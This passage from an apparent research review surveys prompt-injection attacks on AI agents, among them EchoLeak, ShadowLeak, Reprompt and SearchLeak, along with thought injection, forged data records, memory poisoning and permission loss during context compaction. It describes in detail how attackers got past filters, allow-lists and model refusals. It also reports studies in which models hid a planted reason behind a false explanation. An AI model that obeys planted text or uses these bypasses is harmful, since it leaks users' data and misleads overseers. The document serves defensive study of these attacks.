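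Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application to cause concrete damage without depending on specific user behaviour. Nobody is known to have used it against a customer, so "damage" here means what the researchers showed was possible. Willison (2025) considered the flaw less novel, describing it as an extended variant of attacks already known from other products.

The safeguards failed for different reasons. The link remover didn't cover all the notations that Copilot's page could display, and the list of approved sites included a service that would contact unapproved ones. These are ordinary software faults that a programmer can fix completely once someone finds them. The classifier's failure is harder to fix, because the next attacker can write a different email.

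Reddy and Gujral predict which defences would work at each step of the attack, though they ran no experiments. To stop the final leak, they rely on strict limits on the addresses a browser may contact, or on a person approving the use of outside content. They expect filters that look for secrets in outgoing traffic to fail. They also write that EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects, which follows closely from how the attack worked.

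### ShadowLeak

EchoLeak sent data out through the employee's browser. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware reported an attack on ChatGPT that sent data from OpenAI's servers instead. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the attack, which targeted Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends up to half an hour reading sources and writing a report. The user had connected Deep Research to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent also read a message with hidden instructions. Following them, it found an employee's name and address elsewhere in the mailbox and opened a URL containing both.

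The request did not go through the browser, so the browser's list of approved sites could not block it. The victim's company could not see the request on its network either. Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent itself could open.

The researchers had the most trouble at the fourth stage. The agent refused their first, direct request and then several disguised ones. Getting the model to treat the task as legitimate was fairly easy, but getting it to open a suspicious address was much harder. Once they had identified its browsing tool, the agent sometimes made the request but left out the personal data. They finally got it to encode the data first by presenting this as a security measure, so the software that handled the request no longer recognised the data it was sending. Radware reports that this version succeeded every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how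 many tests it ran.

ChatGPT also displayed part of the model's reasoning, which showed the researchers where each attempt had failed. An attacker who can test messages on his own account can see the same kind of information before he sends anything to a victim.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the demonstration was not evidence of a campaign against real victims. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported a variant called ZombieAgent, in which the attacker supplied a ready-made web address for each letter and digit. The agent spelled out the data by opening these addresses in sequence, so it never had to put a secret into an address.

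### Reprompt and SearchLeak

In January 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed an attack called Reprompt. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that an attacker could put a prompt in a link to Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. When a user clicked the link, Copilot ran the prompt as soon as the page opened. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so a user who checked the domain would have found nothing wrong.

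The click replaced the first two stages of the chain, because the attacker's text did not have to wait in a mailbox until a search brought it up. It also changed the third stage, because Copilot received the text as if the user had typed it. A rule against obeying outside content would therefore not have applied to that first prompt. Copilot's safeguard for removing private data from web requests checked only the first request, so the researchers got past it by having Copilot do everything twice.

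Copilot then fetched further instructions from the attacker's server, which could base each one on Copilot's previous answer. No one could tell from the link what the attacker had taken. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the chat.

Varonis stresses that, unlike EchoLeak, Reprompt required no typed question, plug-in or connector. EchoLeak required no click, but the attacker had to wait for the victim to ask Copilot a suitable question. An employee who asks Copilot questions all day but never follows links is therefore more exposed to EchoLeak, while someone who rarely uses Copilot but clicks on Microsoft links is more exposed to Reprompt.

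Microsoft had patched Reprompt by the time Varonis published it, and the attack did not affect enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June 2026, Varonis disclosed a related attack that did affect them. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a link that opened Copilot's enterprise search with a prompt already in it. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into the address of an image. Subject lines sometimes contain login codes, which could let an attacker into other accounts.

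Microsoft's software made such images harmless by converting the answer to plain text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the conversion. Microsoft's list of approved sites included Bing, whose image search would fetch any address given to it, as Teams had done in EchoLeak a year earlier. Taler recommends checking every approved site for services that fetch addresses on request.

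Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for this flaw, rates it critical, with a score of 6.5. It records that the attack required the user to act, that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw and that nobody had exploited it.

### When the attacker wants an action

Limits on outgoing requests might have stopped these four data thefts, but they do much less against an attacker who wants the agent to change something. Suppose the dishonest supplier's email gets the office assistant to replace Harlow's bank details in the payment records with the supplier's. Once the database accepts the change, the company's next payment to Harlow goes to the supplier. The assistant has contacted only a system it uses every day. The company could stop this by having someone confirm new bank details by telephone, using a number it already had.

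Altered code may do its damage later. An instruction in a bug report could lead a coding agent to weaken a password check, but the change would have no effect until the company released the new version. A reviewer who read the change closely could notice it before then.

A suppressed email is harder to detect. If planted text made the assistant leave Harlow's complaint out of the morning summary, a log of its actions would look normal, because the assistant would have called only the tools the manager wanted it to call. EchoLeak included a small case of this, when Copilot omitted the attacker's email from its sources.

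Researchers have shown that attacks can cause harmful actions as well as leaks. The Hacker News describes Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack that exploits users' trust in confirmation messages to run malicious code through Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat for programmers. It also describes a flaw involving the code editor Cursor and Amazon's Bedrock service that could let people without administrator rights change spending limits. A company can sometimes reverse a harmful action, for example by restoring a database or recalling a payment, but it can't undo the leak of a customer list that a competitor has already read.

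### What people have planted on the web

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak were all researchers' demonstrations, and the suppliers fixed the flaws. To find out what other people are attempting, two groups searched the public web for planted instructions.

Google published its results in April 2026. Its researchers searched for typical prompt-injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's Gemini model then judged whether each passage was out of place, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. Gemini's check mattered because most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

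Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for an AI to change its tone. Some site owners wanted better summaries of their pages, and others wanted AI systems to promote their business. Still others tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer. Google judged the deletion commands unlikely to succeed and found little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

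Google reported a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no absolute count, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google did not report any confirmed theft or damage. It expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attackers use AI to lower their costs.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) count prompt injections planted in web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such injections, and added results from two services that scan internet-facing servers. After checking the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Of those pages, 9,676 were in the Common Crawl data, or about one in every 124,000 addresses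 searched.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading AI systems | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Replacing the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Improving the reputation of a product, site or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

One injection could have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total. Nine of the 13 data theft attempts targeted the system's own instructions, and four targeted secrets. Another 157 injections, which the researchers counted under disruption, were meant to make an AI system run commands, some of which would delete files or database tables.

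The text was in content supplied by the site's own operator in 78% of cases, and in comments or other user contributions in 1.4%. Much of this activity is a dispute between site owners and the companies that collect their pages. About two thirds of the affected pages found in an archive had already contained an injection a year earlier.

Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the injections to 13 models in four formats and asked for summaries of the pages. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. Plain text loses the formatting that shows a passage was hidden from human readers. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. Some of the low rates for other formats are misleading because long pages often exceeded what a model could process, so it produced no usable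 summary. The models had no tools, so the experiment covers the third stage of the chain but can't measure how often an agent would have leaked data or run a command.

Both studies searched for known phrases, so they may have missed attacks with unusual wording. Such a search would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which was written as an ordinary message to a colleague. A hostile site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and show the archive's crawler a harmless page. Neither study covered private mailboxes, shared documents or most social media, so neither would have found attacks delivered by email, such as EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

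## How attackers manipulate an agent's reasoning

Most of the attacks described so far planted a command that the model followed. An attacker can also interfere with the reasoning that leads to a decision. One method is to write text that looks like the model's own reasoning, so that the model continues from a conclusion it never reached. Another is to supply evidence, false or even true, that leads the model to a wrong decision while it is still working on what its principal asked for.

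### Text that poses as the model's own reasoning

Developers train models to build on their own written reasoning, called a chain of thought, and many models mark where it starts and stops with thinking tags. Thought injection is a prompt injection written to look like such reasoning. In his document, the dishonest supplier would replace the instruction to send him the customer list with a passage in which the office assistant seems to weigh the request, recalls that the manager has approved it and decides to go ahead.

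Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, measured how strongly a model follows the text in its reasoning. They asked three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one entry that normally appeared in over 99% of answers, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave out Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. With hostile reasons like this, the expected entry appeared in only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and about 8% of those from two Qwen3 models.

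Hao and colleagues could edit the reasoning because they ran the models themselves. An attacker who emails the agent can't do that. The email reaches the model in a tool result, so a thought injection works only if the model treats part of that result as its own reasoning.

### Role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models judge who is speaking largely from how the text sounds rather than from its role label, and that they therefore trust text that imitates a trusted role as if it came from that role.

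To test this, the researchers needed to measure which role a model internally assigns to a passage. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and recorded the numbers the model computed for each token. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from these numbers. Because the text was the same under every label, the probe could learn only from differences the label caused.

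They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%. The score was 83% when they removed all the labels, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text. In a larger test on four models, text that sounded like a user scored 76% to 88% as user text even inside a tool label. A command hidden in a web page also reaches an agent as user-sounding text inside a tool label.

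The researchers had a separate model write fake reasoning in the target model's style, then added it to a request. They first tested the attack on jailbreaking. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of harmful requests in a standard test. Adding the fake reasoning raised compliance to more than 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models.

Agents were vulnerable too. The researchers gave an agent access to a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page. A planted command to upload the file succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. When the researchers added fake reasoning to the command, it succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts on every model.

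Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% of cases compared with 63%). But success fell from 61% to 10% when another model rephrased the fake reasoning to remove the target's stylistic habits while keeping the argument.

The probe also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues put the same command in 212 wrappers, some of which simply labelled it as written by the user, and ran 1,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group where the command scored lowest as user text, and in 70% in the group where it scored highest. A wrapper could also have made the command more persuasive in ways the probe doesn't measure, but the link held when the researchers controlled for the role stated in each wrapper.

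Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attack patterns. If so, models will need new training for each new style of attack. They also warn that a model taught to distrust anything that sounds like reasoning would have to distrust its own reasoning. Their probes covered only four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

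However, one result from Hao and colleagues suggests that the position of a text still has some effect. When they put their hint in the user's prompt, the models attributed it to the user. A model treated the idea as its own only when they put the hint inside its actual reasoning. The results may differ because this was a small case study with short hints, whereas Ye and colleagues had a model imitate the target's style.

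### Fake reasoning in an isolated test network

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston et al., 2026) tested thought injection on newer open-weight models. In the first study, a model held 150 invented customer records and had rules against sharing them. The attacker typed a short piece of fake reasoning followed by a request for the data. The models refused every request without the fake reasoning, but leaked data in 8.6% to 11.7% of runs when it was included, depending on the model.

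Typing thinking tags around the fake reasoning raised the leak rate on GLM-5.3-Flash from 3.8% to 13.4%. The increase was smaller on Qwen3.8-27B, from 9.8% to 13.5%, and there was no clear effect on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. About a fifth of the leaking runs exposed the data only in the model's reasoning, where a filter that checks only final answers would miss it.

For the second study, the researchers built an isolated network with an agent's computer, an attacker's server and a server that stored code. They asked the agent to summarise a business document containing a hidden injection. In one version, the injection was meant to make the agent open a connection through which the attacker's server could run commands and read secrets. In the other, it was meant to make the agent copy a project from the code server, add a backdoor (a hidden way in) and upload the result.

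To obtain convincing reasoning, the researchers openly asked each model to carry out the tasks and copied what it wrote as it worked. They also used an ordinary injection that presented the same tasks as a security exercise. They ran each combination 50 times on a fresh system. A person read every transcript and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the whole task.

| Planted text | Target | Remote connection, tags | Remote connection, no tags | Backdoor, tags | Backdoor, no tags |
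|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | MiniMax-M2.5 | 42% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| GLM-5.2's reasoning | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20% | 6% | 14% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2's reasoning | GLM-5.2 | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Ordinary instructions | Either model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 50 runs, a result of 42% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 29% to 56%, and a result of 8% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 19%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of the tags on MiniMax-M2.5. GLM-5.2 was much more resistant, even to its own reasoning.

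The effect of the tags is compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that labels had little influence, because Ye and colleagues varied the genuine labels that the surrounding software adds, while Illendula and colleagues typed imitation tags into a document. The model may treat a typed tag as another sign of who is speaking, and an attacker can fake it. Removing such tags from incoming text would have prevented most of the successful attacks on MiniMax-M2.5, but 8% and 10% of the attacks worked without them.

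A user who read only the final summary would often not have learned of the attack. When GLM-5.2 read text in MiniMax-M2.5's style, its final answer did not mention the injection in 92% of remote-connection runs with tags and 22% of those without. The tags did not have this effect on MiniMax-M2.5, which mentioned GLM-style text slightly less often when they were missing. Both agents almost always told the user about the ordinary instructions.

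The attacker in this test knew which model the agent used and could collect samples of its reasoning in advance. That is easy with an open-weight model and harder with a product that conceals its model or its full reasoning. Illendula and colleagues point out that their best injections contained the target's own plan for the task as well as its style, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The ordinary instructions failed completely, but they came in only one form, so other plainly worded injections might still work. Still, fake reasoning was also the most successful strategy in a public competition to attack agents.

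### False data that looks trustworthy

An attacker can also corrupt the facts that an agent reasons from, without changing its instructions or its reasoning. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that a tool result mixes two kinds of data. In an email, for example, the mail server supplies the sender's address, so an agent has some reason to trust it, but anyone can write what they like in the body.

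The attacker imitates the format of the whole result in the body text, so that the model treats part of that text as an extra record. The dishonest supplier's email could seem to contain a second email in which the company's finance director confirms new bank details for Harlow. An ordinary program would parse this as one email, but a language model is less strict about where each record ends. In tests on GPT-5.2, fake records with the wrong punctuation still succeeded in 36% to 43% of cases.

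Choi and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on products in use. A developer might ask a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a public discussion. When an attacker posted a comment containing what looked like a separate comment from the maintainer, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran the attacker's command. In another attack, the description of a proposed code change contained a fake record of the agent fetching and reading the code. The agents read the harmless code in that record and accepted the real, malicious change. This comes close to thought injection, because the attacker forges the agent's own history.

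In one benchmark, an agent running on GPT-5.2 followed planted instructions in only 0.2% of attempts, but false data misled it in 49.1%. Training against commands had apparently given it little protection against forged records. Unpredictable formats can help prevent these attacks. A fake button on a web page got three browser agents to click on something the attacker had chosen, but it failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers. In the benchmark, adding random codes to field names reduced the success rate of false data attacks to 28.7%. The attacks that still worked mostly added a false item to a list, such as a payment in an account history, which the agent then included in a total. An attacker can similarly feed false values into a plan that a user has already approved.

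OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports.

### The one-relation attack

The planted evidence can even be true. Suppose the manager asks the assistant whether to renew a supplier's contract after three late deliveries. The supplier points out that one delivery date fell on a public holiday. Two late deliveries remain, but the assistant may treat the remark as an answer to the whole complaint and recommend renewal.

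*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents the one-relation attack, an automated method based on this kind of mistake. It targets a warrant, the unstated step that connects evidence to a conclusion. In one example, a model had correctly judged some code vulnerable because of how the code handled HTML, the language of web pages. The attacker added a note saying that the code wrote to memory within the proper limits, which was true but irrelevant to the HTML flaw. The model then changed its verdict to safe, with a stated confidence of 98%.

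The attacking model, GPT-5.6-luna, receives the question, the evidence and the correct answer. It reconstructs the warrants and ranks them by how much the answer depends on each and how easily the evidence allows an objection. It then writes up to ten sentences that cast doubt on the top-ranked warrant without stating the wrong answer. Each test adds one sentence to the original evidence without removing any of it.

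A simple model shows how one true sentence can change an agent's answer. Suppose each possible answer has a score, and each warrant adds to it. Let γ be the correct answer's lead over a rival, d the extra support that one warrant gives the correct answer over that rival, and η the largest share of the warrant's strength that a true sentence can remove. Removing a share t reduces the lead to γ − dt, so the rival can overtake the correct answer only if dη is greater than γ. If γ = 1, d = 2 and η = 0.6, the lead can fall to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which changes the answer. If η were 0.4, the correct answer would stay ahead by at least 0.2. The derivation assumes that scores add up and that the sentence affects only one warrant, which may not hold for real models.

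Hu and colleagues tested eighteen models on 1,000 biomedical questions and 1,000 pieces of code, half of which was vulnerable. They counted only the questions that each model had first answered correctly. On average, the best of ten attempts overturned 54.9% of these answers for the eight proprietary models and 80.0% for the ten open-weight models.

The attacking model has a considerable advantage here because it is given the correct answer and the target's response to each sentence. On the medical questions, the first sentence overturned about 19% of the proprietary models' correct answers, and 58% had been overturned after ten sentences. In a version that was harder for the attacker, it had to choose one sentence without testing it on the target. Those single sentences still overturned 27% of the medical answers and 21% of the code verdicts of GPT-5.6-terra, the proprietary model with the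 best medical score.

The 80.0% figure makes the overturned answers look more firmly held than they were. On the code test, the open-weight models were right 54.4% of the time before the attack, when guessing would have given about 50%. The attack overturned 93.1% of their correct verdicts, many of which were probably lucky. On the medical questions, where these models did better, it overturned 66.8%, much closer to the 57.8% for proprietary models.

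The content of the sentence also mattered. In a smaller comparison with three attempts per question, the attack did 26.5 percentage points better than a neutral restatement of the evidence and 22 points better than an objection to a minor warrant. Extra text and repeated tries therefore can't explain the whole effect.

The experiments measured the models' verdicts but did not let the models act on them. To use the method against a working agent, an attacker would need a place to add a remark to the evidence, such as a comment on proposed code. The attacker would also need some control over the question the agent has to answer, or luck in which question it is given.

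### Why a filter for commands has nothing to find

Prompt injection filters usually look for text that tells a model to do something or to ignore its earlier instructions. The sentence about memory limits does neither. A forged record contains a name, a date or a price, like the real records around it. Choi and colleagues tested one such filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, which detected 326 of 935 planted instructions and none of their 108 data injections.

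They also tried a model that checks whether an agent's actions fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and sent the other 14 to a person for review, but gave the right reason in only one case. The agent was still doing what the user had asked, and only its facts were wrong, so comparing its actions with the request revealed little.

Fact-checking can't catch a true remark that the agent gives too much weight. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-luna judge whether the source supported each added sentence and, separately, try to identify the added sentence. Of the attacks that had worked against Luna, 83.1% on medical questions and 90.9% on code passed both checks. The judge found an invented fact in 11.9% of these medical attacks, so some added sentences were less truthful than the method intends. Because Luna had also written the attacks, a different judge might have done better.

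Having several models debate the answer didn't help either. Hu and colleagues selected cases so that the team's decision was wrong half the time before the debate. After the debate, it was wrong 59.5% of the time. All the models had read the same misleading sentence, so the debate gave them no independent evidence against it.

Thought injection may give a filter more to detect, since the injected text has to resemble the target model's reasoning. Illendula and colleagues suggest training a classifier to flag incoming text with this resemblance. Ye and colleagues suggest comparing a passage's labelled role with the role that a probe detects, but neither group tested its suggestion.

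### Whether more reasoning protects a model

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that open-source models generally resisted prompt injection better when they used more reasoning tokens, and suggests that longer reasoning helped them recognise and follow the directives they had been given. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, reports a modest benefit for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on computer-use tasks, where attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time with extended thinking and 14.4% with standard thinking. For Claude Mythos Preview, both rates were about 0.4%.

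Other tests found the opposite. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that switching on thinking in Qwen-Flash raised the success rate of attacks in nearly all scenarios, from 33% to 66% for one type of attack on banking tasks. The paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the attacker's goal but not at recognising the attack. VentureBeat reported a slight difference in the same direction for Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser with safeguards on, where attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts with thinking and in none of the 129 test environments without it. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks succeeded against the later Claude Opus 5 in a test of the same size, so any effect of thinking on Anthropic's recent models in this test is small.

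Truthful but misleading evidence also affected reasoning models more than ordinary ones in some cases. On the medical questions in the one-relation study, all five reasoning-oriented models were easier to mislead than their ordinary counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 models did 21 to 28 percentage points worse than Qwen2.5 models of the same size. On code, the DeepSeek models were again easier to mislead, but the reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 were harder to mislead. These models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

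The largest reported effect comes from jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user. Fortune (2025) described a study in which harmless material filled a model's reasoning before the model reached a harmful request. The attack's success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 51% with reasoning of natural length and at least 80% with extended reasoning. An outsider who controls only a single email may not be able to lengthen an agent's reasoning as easily.

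*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) offers a way to understand the mixed results. It measures how much of the variation in an agent's final behaviour is already settled when the agent reads an injection, as a share from 0 to 1. Turning on thinking lowered that share by 0.24 (uncertainty range 0.09 to 0.46). More of the decision was made during the reasoning, which can lead a model either to reject the injection or to follow it. The shift was largest when the injection appeared to come from the user, because the agent then faced two requests that both looked legitimate.

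Noticing an injection wasn't enough for the agent to resist it. The agent discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it complied, and in nearly half of those where it resisted. Illendula and colleagues saw the same problem in their first study, where models sometimes concluded that they were under attack and still wrote the protected data into their reasoning.

Together, the results suggest that longer reasoning helps when a model has a clear rule about whose instructions to follow and time to apply it. The rule helps less when the attacker supplies the facts, or a conclusion that the model mistakes for its own. This is a conjecture, because the experiments used different models and attacks.

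### What a written chain of thought can show

If the office assistant sends the customer list to a stranger, the manager might ask it why. Hao and colleagues asked models a similar question after a planted sentence had caused them to leave out Einstein. The models disclosed the planted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases when it was hostile, and in 14% to 71% when it was plausible. Otherwise they gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting to cover more fields of science.

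Hao and colleagues call this concealment, and found that one model's internal activity during these answers resembled patterns linked to flattery and, less strongly, to dishonesty. This resemblance doesn't show that the model intended to deceive. Either way, the manager gets an explanation that sounds reasonable but is wrong.

The reasoning recorded at the time is better evidence, since in these experiments it contained the planted sentence, but it can be incomplete. Research from 2023 found that biased prompts changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which tested counting, 30 of 80 correct answers on inputs beyond a model's usual limit came with no written-out count, so the text didn't show how the model reached them. The paper also notes that some providers display only a summary of the reasoning, which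 may omit details an investigator needs.

A complete and honest record can also mislead. In the attacks by Choi and colleagues, the coding agents asked for permission before running a command and explained that the maintainer had recommended it. The agents accurately reported what they had inferred from a forged comment, and their explanation made the request look safe to approve. To discover the forgery, the developer would have had to open the original discussion and check who wrote the comment.

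## How manipulation persists in memory and spreads between tools and agents

A planted command or forged comment affects an agent only while it is in the agent's context. When the manager starts a new conversation, the dishonest supplier's email is no longer in the context, and the supplier has to wait until the assistant happens to read it again. He can avoid the wait if his text reaches a place the assistant will read later, such as a saved note, a conversation summary, a tool's description or a message from another agent. None of this changes the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training.

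### From a document to a trusted note

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile entries in the notes an agent keeps between sessions. Suppose the supplier sends the manager a guide to his invoicing system. One paragraph says that companies normally confirm new bank details through a certain website, which the supplier controls. The manager asks the assistant for a summary. The assistant has standing instructions to save useful facts about how the company works, so it also saves a note that new bank details are confirmed through that website.

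The note contains the claim but not its source. Three weeks later Harlow changes banks, the harness retrieves the note, and the assistant treats the claim as company practice. The guide is no longer in the context, so a filter that checks incoming documents won't catch the claim.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways for content to enter an agent's long-term memory. A text can tell the agent to remember something. A standing instruction can tell it to save whatever seems relevant, as in the example. The agent can save a summary of a long session, and some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the first way requires a command from the attacker. In the other three, the model decides what to keep, so the attacker only has to make a claim look worth keeping. Repeating the claim across several documents helps,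 because models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance when summarizing.

The researchers tested 3,240 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker could plant text in material the agents read, but could not see or edit their memory and did not know which model they used. After each task, the researchers checked the agent's memory for the planted instruction. They then opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the response reflected the instruction. A language model made both assessments, and people checked a sample of them.

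| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: followed later, if saved | HERMES: saved | HERMES: followed later, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for the user to say yes | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact that looks worth saving | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
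| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

An attack has to succeed at both steps, so its overall success rate is the product of the two rates. Planting a false fact in OpenClaw succeeded in about 0.5% of cases (0.083 × 0.059), while a delayed command in HERMES succeeded in about 70%. Averaged across attack types, the rate was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. A response counted as a success if it reflected the instruction in words or in a tool call, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would have caused harm.

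HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw and puts its stored memory in the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve memories more freely are easier to poison, but the two agents differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers supplied the planted text in a block marked as untrusted instead of having the agent fetch it. That warning may have made the agents more careful than in normal use.

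Filters for prompt injection missed many attacks. PromptArmor, which had the best balance of detections and false alarms, caught 84% of attacks with explicit commands or triggers but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Retraining two other filters on examples of memory poisoning helped modestly, but false alarms continued or increased.

Earlier studies often gave the attacker more help. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that one well-known attack reportedly inserted its entries over 95% of the time, largely in idealised settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises attacks that assume access to the agent itself or to its memory store. Systems other than OpenClaw and HERMES are also vulnerable to memory poisoning. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems on 155 tasks spread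 over several sessions. All five were susceptible, but the effects of the poisoned entries differed substantially.

### How a summary can change what an agent may do

An agent can also lose track of permissions within a single long task when the harness shortens the history, a step called context compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents have a model write a summary of the history. After compacting, Codex warns the user that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

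Suppose the manager begins a long task by telling the assistant not to contact Harlow's finance team without asking her first. After two hundred tool calls, the harness compacts the conversation. If the summary lists the unfinished work but omits her restriction, the assistant has no record of it.

Ordinary performance tests may not reveal such a loss, because an agent can finish its task while breaking a restriction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that two models with context windows of a million tokens did about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens.

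A summary can also supply permission that the user never gave. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Progent, a defence that uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted actions and blocks all others. Progent takes the latest user message as the request, so it can draw permissions from a summary inserted as a user message. Claude Code, and Codex when it compacts locally, insert summaries this way, and did so in all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in the study.

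In one case, a user asked a banking agent about his spending in March. A transaction contained an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent refused the payment because the user had only asked about spending. A summary then listed the refused payment as unfinished work. Progent derived a new policy from that summary, which allowed exactly one payment, to the attacker's account.

Whether the new policy named the attacker's account depended on where the researchers placed the summary. It did so in 16 of 30 banking runs when the summary was placed as a user message, but in none of 28 runs when the same kind of summary was placed as a tool result.

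Stating the correct account number did not reliably protect the user. In a further test, the user gave his landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from the attacker and listed a different account, but contained no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while one based on the user's own words never did. When the newer GPT-5.5 wrote the policy, the rate was still 59%. Under the summary-based policy, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

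Newer models flagged 219 of the 220 planted commands that they kept in their summaries. They rarely flagged false data, because a false account number on a notice looks just like a real one.

Fei and colleagues prove that this weakness affects any system that sees only the text and not who wrote it. Let D measure how much the text of legitimate records differs from that of forged ones, from 0 if the two are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. The system's probability of allowing a legitimate payment can exceed its probability of allowing a forged one by at most D. If D is 0.2 and the system allows 90% of legitimate payments, it must also allow at least 70% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates the format perfectly, D is 0, and the system allows both equally often. Reliable information about who wrote each record can overcome this limit, but a better summary of the text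 can't.

Leaving the attacker's details out of the summary didn't always help either. Under 78 of 410 banking policies based on summaries without the account number, Progent still allowed the attacker's payment because the policy didn't restrict who could receive it.

These results depend on Fei and colleagues' decision to have Progent write a new policy for each request. Progent's own software writes one policy per session, which a later summary can't alter. The researchers changed this because the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 with new ones. A developer who wants an agent to handle several requests in one session would face the same choice.

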